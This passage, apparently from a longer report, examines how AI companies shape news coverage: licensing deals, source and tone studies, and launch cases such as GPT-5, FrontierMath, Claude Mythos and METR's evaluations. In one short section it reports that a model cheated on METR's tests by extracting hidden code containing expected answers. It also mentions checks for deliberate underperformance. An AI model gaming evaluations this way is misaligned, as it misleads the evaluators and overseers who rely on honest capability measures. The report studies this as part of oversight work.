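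A licensing deal is also harder for the payer to leave than an advertising deal. An advertiser can cancel next month's campaign, but a company that has signed a licence for three or five years must normally keep paying until the contract ends, so any pressure should be greatest as renewal approaches. Other licensing deals pay by use. Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, according to how much Amazon's AI products use Reach's articles, so Reach's income from the deal can vary from month to month.

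A publisher might also fear losing its place in a chatbot's answers. The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), by the marketing companies OtterlyAI and PressRanger, found that ChatGPT cited pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal 48% more often than pages from publishers without one. But the figure across all the AI search services in the study was 46%, so these may simply be publishers that every service cites often.

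Lawsuits give publishers the opposite interest, which could make a paper too harsh on a company such as OpenAI. In a June 2026 speech, A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, accused technology companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property" and said that the paper had spent $20 million on lawsuits. *Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?* (Hertsgaard, 2026) notes that the Times newsroom did not report the speech, and attributes the silence to a tradition of not writing about oneself or one's competitors. Le Monde did cover the speech, although it has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. One speech is weak evidence, but neither paper's coverage of it followed its financial interest.

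### Testing whether a deal changes coverage

There appears to be no published study of whether AI companies' licensing deals or advertising changed how outlets cover the companies that pay them. The data for such a study exist, since the dates of many deals are public and the articles are archived.

The basic comparison would follow outlets before and after they signed with OpenAI and set them against outlets that did not sign. Suppose that outside comment appeared in 40% of both groups' stories about OpenAI at first. Later it appears in 34% of stories at the outlets that signed and 38% at the others. Both groups fell, perhaps because newsrooms had less time, so the change linked to the deal is

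(34 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −4 percentage points.

Outlets that sign may always have been friendlier to AI companies, but a constant difference cancels out. The researcher should still check that coverage in the two groups followed similar trends before the deal, because a gap that was already growing would not cancel out. Publishers signed at different times (News Corp in May 2024 and the Washington Post in April 2025, for example), which makes a single event in the AI industry less likely to explain the change.

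The money might also change an outlet's reporting even if the outlet has no wish to please the payer. *Financial News Production* (Hu, 2024) compared different outlets' coverage of the same companies and found that swings in advertising revenue changed both the quantity and the quality of financial news. A licence fee could likewise pay for another AI reporter, whose work would improve coverage of every AI company and could hide a favour to one of them. Repeating the calculation for a company that did not pay would address this. Anthropic could be that company for deals up to May 2026, since none of the licensing deals on Press Gazette's list is with Anthropic. If outside comment fell by four points in stories about OpenAI but rose by three in stories about Anthropic, the payer's advantage would be seven points.

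The New York Times takes money from Amazon and is suing OpenAI, so a researcher could study the effects of both relationships in one newsroom. They could check whether its stories became gentler on Amazon after the May 2025 deal and harsher on OpenAI after the December 2023 lawsuit. Axios' deal should come up for renewal around January 2028, so they could also check whether its coverage softens in the months before.

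Small effects would be hard to detect. If about 40% of stories include outside comment, the basic comparison would need roughly 3,000 stories in each of its four groups (signers and non-signers, before and after) for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, and about 750 per group for a ten-point change. Both numbers would be higher in practice because stories from the same outlet resemble one another. Few outlets publish that many stories about a single AI company, so researchers would have to combine many outlets and would probably miss a change as mild as the one Vargo and Amazeen describe. Researchers should also count each outlet's stories about a lawsuit, a safety failure or another embarrassment that the rest of the press covered, because the recall study suggests that an outlet may protect a company that pays it by leaving a story out.

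## What analyses of AI news show about sources and tone

An AI company can influence news coverage without paying the outlet, by supplying the event a story reports and the people it quotes. Researchers who have counted sources in AI news mostly find that companies do both. Others have measured tone and find that a good deal of the news is wary of AI, at least in North America.

### Who spoke about AI before ChatGPT

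The figures that critics of AI coverage cite most often date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, written for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' announcements, initiatives or new products, which included running shoes and sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government.

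The Reuters Institute's announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reported that a third of articles were based on industry sources, while the institute's later publications reported that a third of the distinct sources were from industry. These are different measures, because an article can cite one executive and four critics.

Journalists can ask university researchers for outside comment, but many of these researchers also work with companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned, between 1980 and September 2019, the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 49 scholars with industry ties made up 16% of the group and received 64.8% of the mentions, but only 18.3% of the academic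 citations.

A statistical model that allowed for differences in citations, career length, gender and field estimated that industry ties went with 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States. The team warned that these estimates were very uncertain, and the raw figures give smaller ratios. In Britain, 20 scholars with industry ties shared 56.6% of the mentions and the other 130 shared 43.4%, so the average scholar with such ties had

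(56.6/20) ÷ (43.4/130) ≈ 8.5

times as many. The same sum for the United States gives 10.7. A few famous people account for much of this, since ten scholars in each country received at least 70% of the mentions and more than half received none. Companies may also have hired scholars who were already famous, in which case the publicity came before the industry ties.

One tabloid reporter told the researchers about reworking quotations from other outlets' stories. Quotes from a single interview can therefore appear in several outlets, so a count of quotations will overstate how often reporters consulted experts.

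*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes a study of newspaper coverage in Canada from 2012 to 2021, which included interviews with the journalists who wrote it. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the most cited critic of AI, was mentioned 71 times. One journalist asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

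Bengio's later career shows that a count of names can reveal little. The Canadian team had counted him among AI's advocates, but in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, put the probability of a catastrophe at 20%, and became one of AI's best-known critics. Dandurand and colleagues still objected to coverage of the letter, arguing that it had drowned out well-documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. Their objection concerns how the press divided its attention and leaves open whether the warning was correct.

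### The New York Times in early 2024

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned, while people from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. The newspaper relied this heavily on industry sources even though it had sued OpenAI only weeks before.

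Barakat's article gives neither the number of stories nor any measure of agreement between coders, so the 67% could be quite imprecise. The figure also doesn't show that industry's share has doubled since 2018, because the country, the outlets and the method of counting all differ. Some people from companies were in the news because of something they had done. For example, the sample included a story about the dismissal of a lawsuit that X, Elon Musk's social network, had brought against a group that studies online hate. A reporter could hardly avoid mentioning Musk in that story, which is different from relying on his opinion of a model.

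Barakat also noticed that the Times called people from industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". She thinks the word "outside" subtly lowers the professor's standing. It may, but readers also learn from it that the professor has no part in the work, which they need to know to judge the comment.

### Sources and tone in the same stories

Most researchers record either sources or tone. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) recorded both for 208 articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, so they too predate ChatGPT. Three trained graduate students coded them, and their agreement on a test set generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

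The coders noted whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product discussed. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product.

| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
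| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The top and bottom rows probably contain different kinds of story, since a report on a new product will cite its makers but a report on a wrongful arrest may not. The top two rows are more alike because every article in them cites someone invested in the product. Between those two rows, the share of mainly positive stories is 25 percentage points lower when articles also cite other people. With so few articles, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points. The extra sources may not have caused the whole difference, because reporters may also seek other sources when they already doubt a product.

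Of the 167 articles that cited an invested person, 115 (69%) also cited someone else. This looks far better than health news, where Bossema and colleagues found a new outside expert in only about 7% of stories. But the other source could be a satisfied customer or a politician, and the articles came from three of the best-staffed newspapers in the United States.

Among articles that cited only people with a stake in AI, 38% in the New York Times and 7% in the Wall Street Journal still stressed its drawbacks. In these articles, the criticism came from the journalists themselves. Grandiose promises were rare and usually took up one or two sentences linked to someone from industry. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

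### How much of the caution is about AI

The tone of more recent news looks different. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and early September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that were not mainly about AI.

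Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to keywords. A moral counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "safety" or "responsibility". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than other articles to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman accounted for whether each article was positive, neutral or negative, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

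The North American outlets were also more negative than those in other regions when AI was not the main subject. The models rated 33% of their AI articles and 41% of their comparison articles as negative, against 13–15% and 15–25% in the other regions. North American outlets were therefore slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman conclude that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting rather than a special alarm about AI.

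The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points supports this conclusion less than it seems to. According to the published instructions, the models rated how each story represented *AI*, not how gloomy the story was overall. A story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so the adjustment removes part of the difference it was supposed to explain. The comparison articles are better evidence, though the models seem to have rated the representation of AI there too, even though those stories hardly discussed it. The benchmark is also unusual because it includes the Chinese state-owned China Daily. North American news may stand out partly because some of the other outlets have less freedom to be negative.

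To check the coding, pairs of people rated the keywords each model gave for 100 articles. They judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant. The two models often disagreed. According to the published coefficients, the odds that GPT-4o would find a cautionary moral were about half the odds for Gemini (e^−0.727 ≈ 0.48), although both read the same articles. North American coverage was more cautionary whichever model did the coding, so the comparison between regions is more trustworthy than either model's total.

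The list of cautionary words also includes "trust", "security" and "transparency". A story that repeats a company's long account of its safeguards at a model launch could easily count as cautionary.

### Which dangers the news reports

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which AI harms appear in news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They downloaded 31,252 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and had GPT-4o summarise every harm the articles attributed to AI. The model found at least one such harm in 12,385 articles, or about 40%, and then sorted the harms into seven categories.

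The researchers checked the model's sorting against their own labels for 300 harms. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Missing pages and paywalls kept the researchers from downloading more than four-fifths of the articles they had identified, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented. Piper and Pearman's North American sample consisted entirely of subscription newspapers.

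Among US articles that reported a harm, 37% mentioned social, economic or environmental damage and 31% mentioned malicious use. Only 20% mentioned failures, limits or dangerous capabilities of AI systems. Malicious use was a broad category, so the 31% is not evidence that the press wrote a lot about AI-assisted weapons. In right-leaning outlets it included complaints that the government would "make AI woke", and in left-leaning outlets it included fears about far-right propaganda. Very few articles in the left-leaning outlets discussed whether AI could advise terrorists on biological weapons.

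*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's study of 27 countries, had a separate category for existential risks. These appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, compared with 50.6% for societal risks. The coding was less reliable here. Two of the researchers agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,060 harms (0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha), but GPT-4o's labels scored only 0.60 against theirs. They kept the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the true cases. In some of these, more than a third of its labels were still wrong, although many of the mistakes were near misses. The 7.24% figure is therefore rough.

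If these counts are even roughly right, the dangers that AI companies test for and describe in system cards make up a small part of the news about AI's harms. A researcher would therefore learn little from a count of all AI news about how reporters handle the claims in a system card, and would have to pick out the launch stories first.

### When the company sounds the alarm

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen says he thinks most AI coverage is led by industry and rather uncritical. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. He also reports the opposite complaint, quoting a computer scientist who called the coverage "sensationalised crap" and mentioning the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who describes an "AI panic" that puts speculation about extinction ahead of present-day harms.

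The complaints can be true of the same set of stories. In a hypothetical set of 100 stories about AI, 60 report company announcements and quote only company staff. Of those 60, 25 repeat a company's own warning about its technology, and 10 of the other 40 contain criticism from outsiders. A coder would mark 35 stories as negative, close to the share that Piper and Pearman found in North America, but only 10 would contain any outside criticism.

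The numbers are invented, but companies do issue such warnings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for international limits on AI, quotes several. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that superintelligence is probably the biggest threat to humanity's survival. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, says that reporters need to question prominent AI figures who predict that their products will put most people out of work. The media researcher Felix Simon says in the same article that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

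Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has checked a story's claims. Repeating a company's warning that its model can break into banks makes a story negative, even if nobody has verified the warning. Coverage can also be positive because independent programmers have confirmed that a model writes good software.

Worried coverage can even help AI companies, according to João Magalhães and Rik Smit's work in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics assume, and frequent comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But the newspapers presented AI as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks helped the largest technology companies because it left little room for people who want to resist the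 technology.

It is less clear whether warnings bring a company more coverage or more positive coverage. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, from Carma, which sells media monitoring, reports that in 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic, which stresses safety more, had 4%. Anthropic's approach had not brought it substantially more positive coverage either. But ChatGPT is much better known than Claude, so the comparison doesn't show what Anthropic's coverage would have been like without the warnings.

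### What coders would have to record

None of these researchers recorded how reporters got their information. A company quotation in a launch story could have come from an embargoed briefing, an exclusive interview or a public blog post. The samples also mix launches with lawsuits, share prices and opinion columns. To isolate the effect of an embargo or a preview, coders would need to separate out the launch stories and record how the reporter got the information for each one.

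| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The minute when the story and the company's own post appeared | Whether the reporter probably had the material early |
| The terms of access, from the story, the reporter or the company | Whether there was an ordinary embargo, a close-hold embargo, an exclusive or a preview |
| Each speaker's employer, funding and part in the work on that date | Whether a professor's remark is really outside comment |
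| Whether the speaker had used the model or read the system card | How much the comment is worth as a check |
| Each capability claim, who made it, and whether it plays danger up or down | Whether a negative story contains criticism or a company's own warning |
| Which limits in the system card the story mentions | Whether caveats survive |
| Later corrections and follow-up stories | How quickly errors come to light |

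The last row may often stay empty. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, told Straight Arrow that reporters rarely go back to ask whether a product worked, because they have moved on to the next one.

With this information, a researcher could compare stories about the same launch from outlets with and without early access. Companies probably choose larger or friendlier outlets, so the researcher should also compare each outlet's coverage of launches where it had early access with its coverage of launches where it did not. The coders should not know which stories came from outlets with early access, because that could influence what they count as a caveat.

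Many reporters will not disclose their terms, and the researcher would then have to guess from the timing. A long, detailed story that appears within a minute of the company's post was almost certainly ready beforehand, but a reporter with early access may also publish late. Such mistakes make any effect look smaller. Suppose that half of all launch stories are under embargo, and that 50% of these contain outside comment, compared with 30% of the others. If the timing misclassifies a fifth of each group, the researcher will see

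0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46%

in the stories that look embargoed and

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34%

in the rest. A real difference of 20 points would appear as 12. If reporters confirmed the true terms for even a hundred or so of the stories, the researcher could estimate how often the timing misleads and correct for it.

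## Records of AI launches: who could check the claim, and how soon

Some AI launches have left better records than news stories, because participants later described their terms and critics dated their complaints. The five cases below, from December 2024 to November 2026, were chosen because they are well documented, so they can show how a restriction on access works but not how often it does harm.

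The table starts with the claim that the most people could test and ends with the one that the fewest could.

| Claim | Terms of early access | What the company claimed | Who could test it | Time to correction or confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Five developers, filmed and paid, with a non-disclosure agreement | A significant step towards AGI | Anyone, from launch day | Complaints almost at once; OpenAI reversed some changes after three days |
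| Mathematics manuscripts, October 2026 | Everyone could read the manuscripts, but OpenAI kept the model | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Anyone with a proof checker for about 45% of them, specialists for the rest | OpenAI withdrew three after a day |
| o3's FrontierMath score, December 2024 | OpenAI held many of the test problems, and a contract kept its funding of the test secret until launch | About 25%, when other models scored under 2% | The organisation that made the test | One month for the funding, four for a second score |
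| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Selected partners only | Thousands of unknown software flaws | Partners and security firms | Objections within days; an error rate in a later update |
| Anthropic's research speed, August 2026 | One evaluator worked inside the company, which could redact its report | AI had not yet doubled the pace of research | That evaluator | About three months |

### GPT-5: five guests, then everyone

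Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it invited five developers to its headquarters: Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Simon Willison. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video waiver, and he could only guess which model he was about to see. A professional crew filmed the five while they tried GPT-5 for a couple of hours, and OpenAI paid for their time. When Microsoft gave Willison a preview in Seattle in September 2025, it covered his flight, hotel and some dinners but paid no fee.

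Willison was a paid guest, but he told his readers about the payment and described GPT-5 more modestly than OpenAI did. By launch day he had used the model for two weeks, and he called it his new favourite but "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before" (Willison, 2025). On its live stream, OpenAI presented the model as a significant step towards AGI, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

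Browne praised the model more strongly, and some viewers called him a shill. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes Browne's follow-up video, in which he said that the GPT-5 on sale was not the one he had tested. If he was right, the preview was a poor check even though he was honest, because the guests had tried a different product. Browne denied that taking part in the launch had affected him, but Birchtree thought it had amplified his enthusiasm, as happens to people who attend Apple's and Google's events. Running the same prompts on both versions would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI would have to provide the earlier version.

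The public reacted much faster. ChatGPT's forum on Reddit filled with complaints almost immediately, and a post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. Many users objected that OpenAI had removed older models without warning, including GPT-4o, whose warmth some missed. Others thought the new automatic system was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. By Sunday, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring back GPT-4o, raise the limits on GPT-5's slower "reasoning" mode and show users which model was answering them.

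OpenAI corrected the product, but not its claim about it. Users can tell within an hour that a favourite model has gone, but "a significant step towards AGI" is too vague for them to test. First-day complaints can also be unfair, since people who have lost a familiar tool may judge its replacement harshly. Platformer's columnist considers launch day the worst day to review a model. He discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, so someone coding these records strictly might not count his column as outside comment on OpenAI.

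### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is easier to test than a vague claim. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

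About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code in Lean, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof, so a reader with a computer can run the check without trusting OpenAI or following the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement describes the intended problem, but reading a statement takes far less time than reading a proof.

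The other 400 or so manuscripts need specialists to check them. If each took one specialist a week, a single reader would need almost eight years, while 400 readers would finish in a week. How quickly errors are corrected therefore depends on how many qualified people care about each problem. Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts give an error rate of at least 0.4%. The true rate may be higher, because nobody could have read all of the manuscripts in a day.

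Even a perfect proof reveals little about how the model produced it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made headway on about 9% of them. Predicting what the model could do elsewhere requires this figure as much as the proofs, but only OpenAI could verify it while the model was unreleased.

### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

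The organisation Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark from new, unpublished mathematics problems so that the answers could not have been in a model's training data. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and announced a FrontierMath score slightly above 25%. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%.

OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day it unveiled o3. The funding became widely known about a month later, after an Epoch contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier. He also acknowledged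 that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

Unlike an embargo, this secrecy left everyone free to discuss the score, but outsiders had no reason to doubt it. A careful reporter seeking outside comment on o3 might well have called Epoch AI and quoted it as an independent authority, unaware that OpenAI had paid for the test.

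Access to the answers could raise o3's score, though funding alone could not. A company might train a model on the answers or, less obviously, test several versions and keep the one that did best on those problems. Meyer had asked OpenAI whether it used its access in training o3 and was still waiting for a reply. The AI critic Gary Marcus said that the presentation was designed to make OpenAI look closer to AGI than it was. Neither the lack of a reply nor Marcus's criticism establishes that OpenAI broke its promise.

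Epoch had kept some problems back from OpenAI and could use them to test whether access to the others had inflated o3's score. Suppose there were 50. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems should get about 12 or 13 right and would get five or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a result that low would strongly suggest that the score was inflated. But Epoch would need to test the same version of o3 with the same amount of computing, and OpenAI controlled both.

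After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%. That score is not directly comparable with the one OpenAI reported in December, because Epoch used a different set of problems and OpenAI may have given the model more computing time. The public had to wait four months for a score that OpenAI had not produced.

### Mythos: withholding a model because it is dangerous

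Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, citing safety. It said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that Anthropic considered the cybersecurity risks unprecedented. Large firms would get access first through Project Glasswing, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ described as a head start on finding and fixing the flaws.

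The case for giving defenders a head start is strong. A flaw stays dangerous until the maker issues a patch and users install it. If everyone received Mythos on the same day, an attacker would need to find only one unfixed flaw, while defenders would have to fix them all. RTÉ noted that security experts expected some model to reach this level before long, so the delay could only be temporary. It would also achieve less if other models could already find the same flaws, and Nolan's headline suggests that the real risks "may already be out there".

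The restriction also kept out people who wanted to check the claim. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit that often criticizes AI companies. According to the institute's list of its press coverage, she raised two objections on 12 April. In the Observer, she noted that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that does not exist). In the Guardian's *'Too powerful for the public': inside Anthropic's bid to win the AI publicity war*, she said that the limited release prevented independent experts from evaluating the claims.

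A count of findings means little without the missing rate of false alarms. A tool that reports 10,000 flaws and is right about 500 leaves people with 9,500 false alarms to investigate.

The system card would not have helped a reporter much in checking the claim of thousands of zero-days, which Anthropic made in its launch posts. Davi Ottenheimer went through all 244 pages for his security blog, flyingpenguin, and his post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* reports that the word "thousands" occurs once, in a passage about something else. The seven pages on cybersecurity contained no count of zero-days. A researcher who used the system card as the standard for judging launch stories, as Sumner and colleagues used journal papers, would not have found the most newsworthy claim in it.

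Anthropic later published more figures, which Ottenheimer broke down. Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real, or about 1,590. Ottenheimer stresses how much smaller this is than the headline total, and he is right that nobody should describe all 23,019 as real. But the 90.6% rate undercuts much of Khlaaf's first objection, because a tool that is right nine times out of ten is clearly useful.

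How far the rate applies to the unchecked findings depends on how the checkers chose their cases. If they picked at random from the 6,202 serious findings, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and roughly 5,600 of the findings should be real. If they began with the clearest ones, the rate among the rest could be much lower. The checks alone establish only that between about 1,590 and 6,040 of the findings are real flaws.

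They also don't show that Mythos was much better than earlier models. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport writes that early independent tests suggest it was closer to a version of Claude Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. People without access to Mythos can test only whether another model finds the same flaws. That test is easier if they already know which part of the program to examine, because the model then has to search only a few suspicious lines instead of millions.

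Anthropic's security argument justifies keeping the details of unpatched flaws secret, but publishing an error rate would not help attackers. Anthropic could also have compared Mythos with existing tools on old versions of programs whose flaws have been public for years. Checking thousands of findings takes time, so the company may not have had a reliable error rate in April, but it could still have announced how many findings people had checked by then.

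Access restrictions can also fail. PRmoment mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, which Anthropic investigated. It also observes that limited access can make a product seem more important, which may benefit the company commercially whether or not it intended this. Officials had to respond to the warning before outsiders could determine how far it was justified.

### When the government asks for the delay

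Two months later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the US government had asked for this, according to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He thought this was the quickest way to a wide release, which he hoped would follow a couple of weeks later. Willison noted that the model eventually reached general availability in three sizes, called Luna, Terra and Sol.

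As with Mythos, outside researchers could not test the model without permission. The motive was different, however, and not every limited release is a company's attempt to avoid scrutiny. Government approval may add a check if officials examine the model and can refuse approval. But the public still learns only that the government approved a customer, and a company might mention that approval as if it were evidence of safety.

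One outside evaluator, the nonprofit METR, had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and published an evaluation of it on 26 June 2026. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and it trusted neither number. A company could have made the model look far more capable by announcing only the larger number, and readers without METR's records could not have seen why.

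### What evaluators may publish

To get this kind of access, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve the GPT-5.6 report before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But the contract gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

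METR had worked under similar terms on GPT-5 in 2025. It gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the launch, and published its findings on launch day. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also used an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model, which OpenAI answered. METR employee Lucas Sato later listed what the published version left out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions or tone.

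Readers have only METR's word for that, though a list of cuts is much better than no list. METR also had to take OpenAI's word when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning or suppressed its relevant capabilities. METR stated that it had not verified these assurances and had assumed they were true, so even an evaluator that makes its own judgements can depend on the developer for some of its facts.

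METR also depends on developers for access. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units of text for which they normally charge. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download. An evaluator cannot test a closed model before its public release unless the developer provides access.

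In the economic model of repeated access, this dependence would make METR more lenient, but METR's record includes at least one clear counterexample. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also criticised the survey of model use Anthropic had relied on, partly for its small sample. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year, so this criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

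In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it could not publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious users or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine that information and publish their conclusions. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes the terms. Six researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication but could require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of how it designs its models. METR could say publicly whether it considered a cut justified.

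### The assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR's largest study of Anthropic began on 12 August, before that announcement, and its terms were broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

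Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI does part of the research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, and they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

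METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is more serious than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up too quickly, publishing methods that make it faster could increase the danger. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot judge individual cuts without seeing what was removed.

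The published evidence is less certain than METR's conclusion. Its main measure is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader who used only this material could reasonably infer a smaller acceleration than METR did.

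Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) He points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all but urges Congress to obtain the full version. Full publication might not end the disagreement, since METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

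The study did reveal one misleading statement. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

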